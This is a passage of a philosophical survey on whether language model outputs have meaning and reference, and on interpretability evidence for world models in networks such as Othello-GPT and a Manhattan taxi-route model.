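Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning on a particular occasion only if they are produced with certain intentions, and that models cannot plausibly have these intentions. Their main evidence for the first claim is ambiguity. In their example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it to be a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes that is what she means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. If so, her intention helped determine what "bat" meant, even though the context and her audience's interpretation favored the other meaning.

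They find the same dependence on intentions in many other sentences:

- In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them.
- "Malik is quite tall" is true of a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall if the speaker means tall for his age, but not if she means tall for a human being.

If a model produced these sentences without any intentions, nothing would settle what they say.

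"Peano" is not obviously ambiguous, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye need a more general argument to cover it. Any sound or mark could have had endlessly many meanings, and conventions determine which ones it has. These conventions vary between communities. In Toronto "boot" means footwear, but in London it can also mean the storage space at the back of a car. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that a speaker's intention determines which conventions apply to her words. If that is right, no convention applies to a string produced without an intention, whether the string is "Peano" or "bat".

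Mandelkern and Linzen think ambiguity can be resolved in other ways. If a model writes "Kim won't eat the kiwi", the surrounding text or the model's activations may show whether the sentence is about the fruit or the bird. In BERT, for instance, the activations for an ambiguous word form separate clusters for its different senses. The surrounding text isn't always enough, because Sita's audience had plenty of context and still misunderstood her. Activations are a better candidate, since a network could in principle be in the state for the animal while the conversation suggests sports equipment. But a state that separates two senses of a word is not necessarily an intention to use the word in one of them.

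Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow one kind of exception, which they think is rare among people. Suppose Sita overhears the sentence about the bat, doesn't know which kind the speaker meant, and reports "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." Her report gets its meaning from the first speaker's intention. A model might always be in Sita's position, with two differences. It has learned "bat" from a huge number of writers who meant different things, and it usually isn't reporting what any one of them said. This is less of a problem for "Peano", because nearly all the writers who used that name meant the same man.

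Their conclusion is compatible with chatbots being useful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can get true beliefs and even knowledge from a model's output. People also learn about past droughts from tree rings, even though nobody wrote them.

### Borrowing a name without an intention

Koch assumes for the sake of argument that models have no mental states, and argues that the names they produce refer anyway. He treats learning a name and using it later as separate steps. People mostly use names automatically, so he thinks a later use needs no particular intention. The only requirement is that the speaker does not intend to depart from earlier usage, which a system without intentions meets trivially.

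However, Koch agrees that when someone first learns a name, something must connect her future uses of it to earlier ones. In people, this is typically an intention. He argues that training provides this connection in models, because it makes a model use words just as the writers of its training text did. Koch thinks the way developers build language models also excludes cases like the aardvark, which Kripke wanted to rule out.

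That last claim seems too strong. If a user tells a chatbot that Napoleon is her aardvark, it will use "Napoleon" for the aardvark. Koch allows that a chatbot can pick up a name from a user within a conversation, so he could say that the name now inherits its reference from her. But then training alone does not determine which chain a given use belongs to. Moreover, training rewards a model for predicting strings, which keeps names attached to their bearers only because the people who wrote the strings used the names fairly consistently. Koch's argument works if training only needs to have this effect reliably, but it is less convincing if the mechanism has to be directed at reference, as an intention is.

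Pepp (2025) argues that borrowing a name needs no intention. Young children provide some support for this. A four-year-old who overhears her parents mention Peano can ask "Who is Peano?", and she is asking about Peano even if she has never thought about how other people use names. A defender of Kripke can say that she has the intention implicitly. But if the intention requires that little, it is harder to show that a model lacks it.

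### Taking part in an existing practice

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that sceptics should use theories of how uses of words can be about something, rather than theories of how mental states can. Grindrod thinks that models trained only to predict text probably fail the conditions for mental states, but that their words can have meaning because the models draw on an existing language. To support this, Grindrod adapts theories by the philosophers Gareth Evans and Ruth Millikan.

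Evans thought Kripke's condition gave the wrong result for "Madagascar". In his example, the name once referred to part of mainland Africa, and European travellers applied it to the island by mistake. They intended to use it as others did, so Kripke's condition seems to imply that we are still talking about the mainland. Evans proposed instead that each name belongs to a naming practice, which includes information the community associates with the bearer. Producers deal with the bearer directly and can add to this information, while consumers rely on what producers have passed on. Peano's colleagues were producers, and everyone who uses his name today is a consumer.

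Grindrod counts models as consumers because they have stored such information and can use it flexibly, for instance by rephrasing an answer or expanding on it. Evans, however, required speakers to intend to take part in a particular practice, mainly to deal with names with several bearers. Grindrod drops this requirement, so his theory is a modified version of Evans's. He suggests that what is said later in a conversation might settle which bearer is meant.

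Koch offers a related adaptation of Evans, in which a name used by a model refers to the main source of the information that the writers of its training text associated with the name. In the original example, this could have the awkward result that "Peano" refers to Gödel, because the only information in Luke's article is that someone proved incompleteness in 1931, and the ultimate source of that information is arguably Gödel. Real models are trained on much more information about Peano, most of it derived from Peano himself.

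Millikan's theory is further from Kripke's. She holds that people keep reproducing a word because earlier uses of it served a purpose for both speakers and hearers. A particular use gets its meaning from this lineage of uses, whatever is in the speaker's mind at the time. The ants' trail is a coincidence, so it has no place in the lineage. Grindrod argues that a model's words do belong to it, because training makes the model sensitive to why people used a word where they did. Grindrod contrasts this with a bigram model, which chooses each word based only on the one before it.

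It is unclear where the boundary lies between a bigram model and a large language model. Both learn from human text, so if reference depends only on descent from earlier uses, the bigram model's words should refer too. If it also depends on sensitivity to the reasons for using a word, we need to know how much of that sensitivity a model has and what goes on inside it. The answer then depends more on theories of mind than it first appears.

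### An ant, a parrot, a photocopier and a model

Suppose someone teaches a parrot to say Luke's sentence, and someone else photocopies the article Luke read. On an externalist view, the name on the photocopy refers to Peano because the article's author referred to him. This doesn't require the photocopier to have used the name. The table shows whether each case would count as a new use of "Peano" that refers to him, on different views of what such a use requires.

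| What a referring use requires | Ants' trail | Parrot | Photocopier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A causal link to Peano through earlier uses | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| That link and an intention to follow earlier use (Kripke) | No | No | No | Only if it has such an intention |
| A mechanism that keeps new uses in line with earlier ones | No | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes |
| Information taken from a naming practice (Evans, adapted) | No | No | No | Yes |
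| Reproduction explained by the word's function (Millikan) | No | Probably not | Arguably | Yes, on Grindrod's reading |
| A mind that intends to communicate | No | No | No | No, according to the sceptics |

A causal link alone is too weak a condition for reference, since it would let the parrot refer to Peano. Koch's mechanism can exclude the parrot and the photocopier if it has to carry over how people use a word as well as its sound or appearance. A parrot that has learned one sentence can't use "Peano" in another. The photocopier is a less clear case on Millikan's account. People copy the article because readers will understand its words, so the function of "Peano" helps explain why the name appears on the copy, but only through the person who made the copy.

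A language model that recites a memorized passage about Peano is much like a photocopier. Its words can refer to him because the original author's words did. When the model writes a new sentence about him, nobody has written that sentence before, so no author's intention could give it a meaning. Externalists can reply that the name still refers to Peano because of how people have used it before. They can't say this about a name the model has made up, because it has no earlier uses.

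## New names that a model introduces

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use made-up names to test a view they call bibliotechnism, which holds that a model's text has meaning only because people's text does. On this view, language models are cultural technologies that pass on what people have already written, as libraries and printing presses do, and they have no beliefs, desires or intentions. The psychologist Alison Gopnik proposed the comparison to libraries and printing presses.

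### Copied text and new sentences

When a biographer writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564", her words have what Lederman and Mahowald call basic meaning. By their definition, only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce it. In a later printing, the same words have only derivative meaning, which comes from what she wrote, just as the name on the photocopied article about Peano gets its meaning from the original. A copy has derivative meaning even if nobody meant to make it.

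Some very simple language models work much like photocopiers. An n-gram model chooses each word using only the n − 1 words before it. If n is 1,000, the model copies passages from its training text, while if n is 1, it draws single words at random. Lederman and Mahowald think that each of these randomly drawn words keeps its meaning, but that a string of them is not a meaningful sentence. Even if the model happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the order of the words would be an accident.

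They explain how a new sentence can have derivative meaning by describing a program that replaces every name in a sentence with another name from its data. Given the sentence about Shakespeare, it might produce "Plato was born in 1564". This is false but meaningful, even if nobody has written it before. The name and the rest of the sentence come from different places, and the program reliably preserves the structure that connects them.

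Lederman and Mahowald suggest that a model has to preserve intelligibility, meaning that someone could understand the string by following the conventions of the language. Preserving grammar is not enough in general, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense. As a rough test, they ask whether a model trained on intelligible text would reliably produce intelligible text, and whether one trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. Language models seem to pass both parts.

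This suggests one way a large language model differs from a bigram model, which is an n-gram model with n = 2. A bigram model can write "Shakespeare wrote plays", but its choice of "Shakespeare" affects its choice of "plays" only through "wrote". Lederman and Mahowald think a bigram model's longer sentences probably have no meaning, though they find this less clear than for random words. Intelligibility also comes in degrees, so there may be no sharp boundary.

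The comparison with copying fits a neural network less well. A program that draws single words copies each one from a particular page, but a language model chooses a word using weights that many uses of that word helped to set, so no single use is the original.

### Naming the parts of a drawing

Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them, and give true facts about them without revealing who they were. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who published a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald think this name plausibly refers to Robespierre, although presumably nobody had ever called him that.

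In their stronger example, a model draws a new picture out of text characters, names its parts, and describes the picture using the names. Lederman and Mahowald did not test this, but they argue from related experiments that models can do it. Suppose a model draws this face:

```
  o
   \    o
    \  /
  +------+
  | o  o |
  |  __  |
  +------+
```

The model calls the left antenna "Dorvik" and the right one "Pell", and then writes "Dorvik is longer than Pell." That sentence seems to be true, and it would be false if the names were swapped, so "Dorvik" seems to refer to the left antenna. But no chain of earlier uses connects the name to this antenna, which did not exist until the model drew it. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem.

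A bibliotechnist could reply that only the name is new. If the model wrote "Let's call the left antenna 'Dorvik'", every other word would have an inherited meaning, and together those meanings would specify what "Dorvik" names. But naming something seems to take more than a meaningful sentence. If a photocopier copies a page of a play in which a character says "I name this ship Dorvik", no ship gets a name. Someone has to intend to give the name, and according to bibliotechnism the model has no such intention.

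### An intention to refer

Kripke holds that a person who introduces a name must intend to use it for a particular thing. If the model intends to use "Dorvik" for the left antenna, the standard theory of names applies to that name.

Interpretationists can accept that a model intends to introduce a new name, provided that attributing this intention explains the model's behaviour well. As Lederman and Mahowald describe the view, a good explanation gives accurate predictions that are easy to work out and cover a wide range of circumstances. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is a bad explanation, because we have no independent way to tell when the apple wants this.

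Attributing an intention to the model gives better predictions. If a user asks for the same face without Dorvik, we can predict that the left antenna will disappear. If the user asks for a Pell with three strokes, we can predict that the model will then describe Pell as the longer antenna. A complete description of the network's calculations would predict its outputs more accurately, but nobody could use it to work out an answer by hand. But if the model removed the wrong antenna half the time, attributing the intention would no longer predict much, and an interpretationist should give it up.

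"Marion Starlight" is a harder test, because most of the clues also fit Robespierre's ally Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee and went to the guillotine on the same day. To find out whether the model had settled on someone, researchers could stop it after the clues and ask many times from that point who the person was. If the answers varied between the two men, researchers would have little reason to say that the model had intended either. They could also look, before the made-up name appears, for activations that represent Robespierre, replace them with those for another revolutionary, and see whether the clues change. In a similar experiment, changing a planned rhyme changed the next line of a poem.

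Good results would still leave open whether the state in question is an intention. Millière and Buckner describe evidence that models track which attributes belong to which entity in a prompt by adding abstract "binding ID" vectors to their activations. These vectors are lists of numbers that work like matching labels. A mechanism like this might keep "Dorvik" attached to the left antenna. An interpretationist can say that this mechanism carries out the model's intention, just as neurons carry out ours. A representationalist would want further evidence that some internal state has the role of an intention, such as guiding the model toward a result across different tasks. Lederman and Mahowald acknowledge in their preprint that novel reference is also evidence for more generic representational states, which need not be beliefs, desires or intentions.

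### Reference supplied by people

"Dorvik" may get its reference from a person's attitudes. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever proposed in 2021 that the meaning of a model's text depends on what someone could come to know by reading it. On this view, "Dorvik" refers to the left antenna because a reader who takes it that way learns something true about the drawing. Lederman and Mahowald consider this the most promising option for bibliotechnists who think the new names have meaning.

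They object that it also gives meaning to things that have none. Suppose a species of frog evolved to make a croak that sounds like "rain" only on nights before it rains. English speakers could learn about the weather from the croak, but the croak would not be the English word "rain". Defenders of Cappelen and Dever would need to explain why the model's text is different, and they could say that it belongs to English because of how the model learned to produce it. This explains why "longer" has its English meaning, but not how "Dorvik" gets a meaning, since it was not an English word before the model used it.

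The reader's view and the intention view can give a name different referents when the text misleads the reader. Suppose the model's description suggests that "Dorvik" is the left antenna, but whenever someone asks the model to remove Dorvik, it removes the right antenna. On the reader's view, the name refers to the left antenna and the model keeps making mistakes. On the intention view, the name may refer to the right antenna, and the description is wrong. In the earlier case of Sita and the bat, the speaker's intention seemed to matter more than her audience's interpretation. If people judged that the readers' interpretation matters more in the model's case, that would be some evidence for the reader's view.

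The user who writes the prompt could also supply the reference, by intending each new name to refer to whichever part the model introduces it for. This explanation fits most real conversations. Lederman and Mahowald object with a case in which a program that strings words together at random happens to produce the request for a drawing. They think the new names in the model's reply would still refer, although no user intended anything. But they also hold that a random string of words is not a meaningful sentence. Someone who accepts that the prompt is meaningless might reasonably doubt that "Dorvik" refers in the reply.

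A new name might also get its reference from the intentions of the model's designers. A precise thermometer's reading can stand for a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, because its maker intended its readings to stand for temperatures. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends a similar view, that a model's outputs get their meaning from its designers' intentions rather than from the chains of communication behind its training text. Lederman and Mahowald reply that one team might build a model as a chatbot while another builds the same model to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the chatbot's new names referred. This objection is not decisive, because what an instrument's reading stands for can depend on what people built it to do. A bigger difficulty is that a general intention for the model to write English doesn't determine what "Dorvik" refers to.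 The designers would have to intend something more specific, for example that a new name refers to whatever the model's text introduces it to name.

### Having the antenna in mind

Pepp (2025) suggests in *Reference without intentions in large language models* that introducing a name might require less than an intention. As Millière and Buckner explain the proposal, there may be a more primitive capacity for "basic reference", an ability to have a particular object in mind without depending on language. A model might have this capacity because of how it processes its inputs and the text it has generated. Basic reference differs from Lederman and Mahowald's basic meaning, which by definition requires beliefs, desires and intentions.

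The drawing suits this proposal well because the characters that make up the left antenna are in the text the model is processing, whereas a text-only model has never encountered a coconut. The model could therefore have an internal state about this particular antenna, and "Dorvik" could refer to the antenna because the model uses the name when it is in that state.

To test whether an internal state is about one particular thing a model has named, an experimenter could have the model draw a row of five identical antennae and name the second and the fourth. Shape alone would not distinguish the two. If changing one internal state altered everything the model went on to write about the second antenna and nothing it wrote about the fourth, that would suggest the state is about the second antenna. It would not show that the model wants anything or intends to communicate.

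Basic reference is harder to apply to "Marion Starlight". Robespierre is not in the prompt, so any state about him presumably depends on what people wrote about him. The new name would then combine inherited reference with a link the model made itself. It is also unclear whether a system that learned everything from text can have an ability that doesn't depend on language. Pepp could answer that the ability only has to be independent of having a name for the object, as it is when the model draws an antenna before naming it. But critics can ask why this counts as having something in mind, rather than just storing information about where some characters are.

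### The possibility that the name does not refer

Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for a version of bibliotechnism on which most of a model's text has meaning but its new names do not. On this view, the model's sentence "The left antenna is longer" would be true, while "Dorvik is longer than Pell" would be neither true nor false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models lack the intentions needed for literal meaning. If they are right, none of the model's text has literal meaning, including "Dorvik".

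Even if the model's first use of a name doesn't refer to anything, people can start using the name themselves. If a user types "Make Dorvik shorter", she intends to talk about the left antenna, and her use of the name refers to it. The model's later uses could then inherit their reference from hers. On this view, the user can do the same things with the name whether or not the model's first use referred.

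Erratic use of the names would support this view. If the model switched the two names whenever the conversation got long, we would have little reason to think either had a fixed reference. Consistent use would count against the view but would not refute it, since a program that stores names in a table can also be consistent. Lederman and Mahowald think the main problem with the view is that accepting it means denying that seemingly meaningful text has a meaning. They admit that this appearance is not decisive, because wind could also form marks in sand that look like meaningful words.

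### When reference depends on attitudes

If "Dorvik" refers only because the model intends it to, then whether some of a model's words refer depends on whether the model has attitudes. The model would need beliefs as well as intentions, because it can hardly intend to name the left antenna without believing there is one.

Lederman and Mahowald also argue from reference to attitudes. New names seem to refer, and attributing intentions to the model explains this without a new theory of naming, so we should be somewhat more confident that models have attitudes. But we can observe only that the model uses "Dorvik" consistently, which doesn't settle whether the name refers. Someone convinced that models have no intentions can accept that naming requires one and conclude that "Dorvik" does not refer. For an interpretationist, the consistent use is already evidence of an intention, so the claim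 that the name refers adds little. Others will need separate evidence of intentions before they can use this argument.

A name's reference depends on the model's attitudes only if the model introduced the name. Even if models have no attitudes, bibliotechnism allows "Shakespeare" to refer to Shakespeare in a sentence that nobody has written before.

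## Othello-GPT and the test for a representation of the world

A model presumably needs an internal state about the left antenna in order to intend to name it "Dorvik". Such states are hard to find in a chatbot, because nobody knows exactly what it could have learned from trillions of words. Researchers have therefore studied small networks that learn from artificial sequences, because they can list everything such a sequence gives the network to represent. The best known of these networks is Othello-GPT, which learned to continue lists of moves from the board game Othello.

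### Information, use and correspondence

Machine learning researchers often call any pattern of activations a representation. Philosophers usually require more, and Millière and Buckner describe two conditions that many philosophical theories share. The information condition requires a state that represents some feature to reliably carry information about it. The use condition requires that information to guide the system's later processing and behaviour. Tree rings carry information about past droughts, but the tree doesn't use it, so the rings don't represent droughts for the tree.

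Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these conditions into tests for neural networks. Let Z be the state of one square on a board and h the network's activations. The information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) measures how uncertain we are about the square beforehand, and H(Z | h) how uncertain we remain once we know the activations. On average, a probe's loss cannot be lower than H(Z | h), so a low loss on new examples shows that the information is there. For instance, if a square is equally likely to be empty, black or white, H(Z) is about 1.58 bits. A probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits then shows that the activations carry at least 1.38 bits about the square.

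To test whether the model uses this information, an experimenter erases it, as in the study of grammatical number, and checks whether the output gets worse. But the same activations can carry information about many features. An edit meant to erase a square's colour might also blur which squares are empty, and the experimenter could not then conclude from the worse output that the model uses colour. Harding therefore requires that the edit leave the readings of probes for other features roughly unchanged. Real experiments only approximate this ideal. Harding also requires that the state could be wrong about the feature, a condition that *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves out.

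A board or a city has many parts, and a system that represents it must represent how they are related. The philosopher Nicholas Shea holds that representations stand in exploitable relations to the world, such as correlation or structural correspondence, and take part in internal processes that serve some task. In a structural correspondence, the relations among internal states match the relations among the things they are paired with. In a rat's hippocampus, for example, each place cell is most active when the rat is in one location, and the cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together. According to several models of route planning, the rat's brain uses this pattern to find short routes.

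Structural correspondences are easy to find, so they cannot be enough for representation. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines that distances among states in a frog's brain happen to match distances among asteroids in a distant galaxy. The frog's brain obviously doesn't represent the asteroids. For Williams, a correspondence counts only if the system exploits it, which involves two things:

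- Later processing must be causally sensitive to the relations among the internal states.
- The system's success at its task must depend on how well those relations match the relations among the things.

The frog's brain might be sensitive to the distances among its states, but the frog catches the same number of flies whether or not those distances match the asteroids.

### Training on lists of moves

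In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the current colours of the discs, which are not given in a list of moves like "F4, D3, C4".

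Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer GPT network to predict the next move in lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which are occupied from the start. They gave it no rules and no board, and it started with no information about which squares are next to each other.

They trained one version on 20 million synthetic games, in which a program picked legal moves at random, and another on part of a collection of about 140,000 championship games. On new games, the move the synthetic version ranked as most probable was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network.

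Memorization can't explain this result. Othello has four possible opening moves, and Li and colleagues trained another network on 20 million games that never began with C5. This excluded a quarter of all possible games from its training data, but its error rate was still only 0.02%.

Next, they trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20% of squares wrong. A slightly more powerful nonlinear probe got 1.7% wrong at the seventh layer of the synthetic version and, at best, 9.4% wrong for the championship version.

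Training must have produced most of the information that the nonlinear probe used to predict the board. A nonlinear probe might itself compute the board from traces of the moves, but an untrained network's activations also contain such traces, and the same kind of probe got more than 25% of squares wrong when it used those activations.

### Changing a disc inside the network

To test for use, Li and colleagues changed the activations so that the probe reported a different colour for a single square. They did this in small steps of the form

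x′ = x − α × (gradient of the probe's loss on the desired board)

where x is the list of activations and α sets the size of the step. They had to repeat the edit in several successive layers, because later layers partly restored the original colour using information from before the edit.

Changing a disc's colour changes which moves are legal. If N moves were legal on the altered board, Li and colleagues took the network's N most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Across 1,000 test cases, the predictions averaged 2.68 such errors before the edit and 0.12 after it.

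They also tried 1,000 boards that no legal sequence of moves can produce, and the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have seen a game that led to any of these boards, so the edits did not simply switch it to a different memorized game. The best explanation is that it computes legal moves partly from an internal record of where the discs are.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that this record is simpler than it first appeared. The network labels each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. This suits its task because the rules are the same for both players. Linear probes for colour had failed because the pattern that means "black" on one turn means "white" on the next, and a weighted sum of the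 activations can't correct for whose turn it is.

When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. They could then change a square with a single addition:

x′ = x + α × d

Here d is the direction in the activations that stands for "mine", "yours" or "empty". Flipping a disc this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. A linear probe can compute much less on its own than a nonlinear one, so its success is better evidence that the board is represented in the activations. The earlier failure also shows that negative results can mislead, because a probe can miss something if it is trained to detect a slightly wrong feature.

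Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer of the network than the complete board. They suggest that the network uses shortcuts late in the game, when most of the remaining empty squares are likely to be legal moves. But edits to the network's representation of the board still worked in late positions, so it seems to use both the shortcuts and that representation.

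### What Othello-GPT represents

Othello-GPT meets the information condition, since simple probes can read the board from its activations. The edits are strong evidence that it also meets the use condition. Its success depends on its internal states matching the board, because representing a disc wrongly leads to illegal moves. Millière and Buckner treat it as a paradigm case of a world model in a minimal sense, meaning a representation that preserves the structure of a domain and helps produce successful behaviour.

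In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard repeated the test with seven language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They concluded that all seven learned the layout of the board and that their board features were very similar. So the result isn't specific to one small network, although these models were also predicting Othello moves.

However, an Othello position is unusually easy to represent for a system that receives only tokens, because the list of moves and the rules completely determine it. The messages that the octopus intercepted on the cable did not determine what a coconut looks like. Nobody played the 20 million synthetic games, so there were no physical discs for the network's states to be about. The network presumably represents positions in an abstract game, as written chess notation does. This shows that training on prediction can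 produce representations of something that never appears in the data, but not that it can connect a state to a particular thing in the physical world.

### A bag of heuristics

Millière and Buckner describe a stronger standard than having a minimal world model. This standard, global coherence, requires a model to satisfy the constraints that hold across the whole domain. In Othello, for example, different orders of moves can lead to the same position, and a coherent model would treat that position the same way regardless of the order.

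*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 report on an attempt to reverse-engineer Othello-GPT, found that the network seems to compute the board with many independent rules, each covering a small part of it. For example, one rule might be that B4 changes hands if the last move was A4, B4 held an opposing disc and C4 held one of the player's own. The network adds up the results of many such rules, which sometimes conflict. The researchers could not rule out that it had also learned a single compact procedure, but thought this less likely.

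A reader of the report replied that a bag of heuristics may be close to the best this kind of network can do. A person follows a game by updating the board after each move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a network that updated the board once per layer would need about 60 layers for a full game. Othello-GPT has eight, so it has to compute the effects of many moves in parallel, and local rules are a sensible way to do that.

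The finding also concerns how the network arrives at the board, and an untidy method can produce an accurate result. Someone who adds up a bill with a mix of tricks and memorized sums still gets a total that is right or wrong about the bill. The rules threaten coherence only to the extent that they leave the network with wrong or impossible boards in some positions. The synthetic version ranks few illegal moves first, so this must be rare in ordinary games.

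### The taxi model's map of Manhattan

The best-known evidence against coherent world models comes from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), in which Vafa and colleagues trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route was written as tokens for the origin, the destination and the turns in between, such as "N, NW, E". The best network was trained on random walks through the streets rather than shortest routes, and about 99% of the turns it produced were legal.

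They then drew the map that its routes implied. They kept the real intersections in place and added an imaginary street only when no real streets fit a route. The resulting tangle looked little like Manhattan. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they also drew a map from correct routes into which they had inserted errors.

Performance also fell sharply when Vafa and colleagues forced the taxi to make detours. Someone who has memorized common routes often can't recover from a wrong turn the way a driver who knows the city can. They concluded that the network was "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

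That conclusion now looks too strong for the random-walk network. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined its activations rather than its routes. They could identify the taxi's location from the activations with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. They also edited the activations to move the taxi to a different intersection next to its destination. In 93% of 200 test cases, the network's next turn was the one leading from there to the destination. This never happened without an edit, and random edits of the same kind worked only 8% of the time.

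The evidence that the network represents streets is good but less complete. In 89.2% of cases, linear probes correctly predicted which intersection a legal turn leads to. When Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection into the activations and gave the network a turn, the correct next intersection became the most strongly activated one for 76.6% of streets. They also found an internal representation of the destination's direction. When they removed it, the network still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

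The network seems to produce bad routes despite its good map mainly because it sometimes misrepresents the taxi's location. It represents 4,516 intersections in lists of only 1,600 numbers, so the patterns for different intersections have to overlap. When the signal for the current intersection is weak, the pattern for another can override it, and the network may output a turn that is legal at that other intersection but not where the taxi is. This happens mostly on long rides that are still far from their destination, which were very rare in training but more common in the tests.

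Beckmann and colleagues tested this explanation by strengthening the signal for the correct position after every turn. The share of test rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the success rate on detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. More than a quarter of the detour rides still failed, so either the correction was imperfect or the network had problems besides losing track of its position.

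The result also depends heavily on the training data, as these figures from Beckmann and colleagues show:

| Training routes | Intersections the activations identify reliably | Streets a probe recovers | Success on detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Shortest routes with noise | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |

The networks in the last two rows are the same size, so size cannot explain the difference between them. Networks trained on shortest routes also learned to represent direction, but they represented little of the street plan, so Vafa and colleagues' conclusion still seems right for them. Networks presumably learn more about the street plan from random walks because those include many turns that shortest routes leave out.

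### A partial map and a consistent model

A rough sketch of the way to a station can get someone there even if the streets at its edges don't join up. It is a usable partial map, because the person's success depends on its being right about the route. A globally consistent model must also stay consistent in unusual situations and represent a place the same way regardless of the route taken to it. The information and use conditions require only a usable partial map, so inconsistency alone does not show that a network represents nothing.

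A single network can also represent a location correctly and still produce inconsistent continuations. In another of Vafa and colleagues' tests, two different routes of the same length end at the same intersection with the same destination. A consistent network should allow the same continuations after both. The random-walk network often failed this test. But in the 146 such pairs that Beckmann and colleagues examined, the activations after both routes indicated the correct intersection every time, including in the 94 pairs that failed. In those pairs, the network went wrong only later in the ride.

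*What has a foundation model found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related case in physics, in which a model predicted the orbits of planets without having learned a correct law of force. Kepler similarly described the planets' elliptical orbits decades before Newton explained them by gravity. A system can represent where a planet will be without representing why it moves that way. We would expect such a system, unlike one with the right law, to do badly on tasks that depend on the force itself.

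According to Beckmann and colleagues, the 2025 study also found that sequence models tend to group together states that allow the same next moves. A model that does this could have learned which moves are allowed next instead of where it is. The taxi network groups intersections in this way, but it also distinguishes between them. Beckmann and colleagues argue that the grouping is useful, since confusing two intersections with the same legal turns does no immediate harm.

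Some cognitive scientists apply a different higher standard, under which a world model must support planning. Millière and Buckner note there is no evidence that Othello-GPT tries out future moves on its internal board before choosing one. It was trained to continue games legally rather than to win, so planning ahead would have been of little use in training.

### Places and dates in models trained on text

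The same tests are harder to interpret for ordinary text than for lists of moves. An Othello move always changes the board according to fixed rules, whereas people write about coconuts that are absent, imaginary or already eaten. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that if representing something means carrying information about it, nothing special prevents language models from representing the world. Williams is more cautious about this route, because a word's occurrence is a poor guide to whether the thing is present.

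Structural correspondence may be more promising, and early evidence for it came from studying how models represent places and dates. In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-2 and Pythia, two families of language models. The probes could recover roughly where landmarks were and when events happened from prompts that mentioned them. According to Williams, activity along certain directions followed the order of events, so an event that happened between two others also fell between them in the activations.

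Also in 2023, Chen and colleagues tested whether models use such information by editing the activations of two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, along the directions their probes associated with latitude and longitude. When they moved a city's representation away from its true coordinates, the models became significantly worse at completing sentences about which country the city is in. Moving it toward the true coordinates helped only slightly.

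Williams also discusses an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on the relation between countries and their capitals. They found that a model answered "Warsaw" to a question about Poland by adding a particular vector to its activations. When they added the same vector while the model was processing "China" or "Somalia", it tended to produce "Beijing" or "Mogadishu". Although the intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, the result suggests that relations among a model's internal states can affect its answers, which is the first part of exploiting a correspondence.

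The second part of the test is harder to apply to language models, because the statistics of words also resemble the world. People who write about Lisbon often mention Portugal and Porto, so a model that had learned only which place names occur together would have internal states that partly match a map. The model might succeed because its states match the word statistics, and the match to geography might be a side effect. This problem doesn't arise for Othello-GPT, because the moves determine the board exactly.

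Williams proposes a way to separate the two explanations. Text probably pairs Australia with Sydney and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with their capitals, Canberra and Abuja. In such cases, researchers could adjust a model's activations to fit either the facts or the word statistics more closely, then compare how much each change helps. Chen and colleagues tested only the fit with geography. Their results therefore show that the models were sensitive to these directions, but not that real locations explain the models' success better than word patterns do.

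More recent studies have tested representations of space in other language tasks. Beckmann and colleagues cite positive results from Tehenan and colleagues (2025) and Xia and colleagues (2026). They also cite Lepori and colleagues (2026), who found that language models can learn a representation from their prompt and still fail to use it when a task requires it. In those cases, a probe would find the information even though the model wasn't using it.

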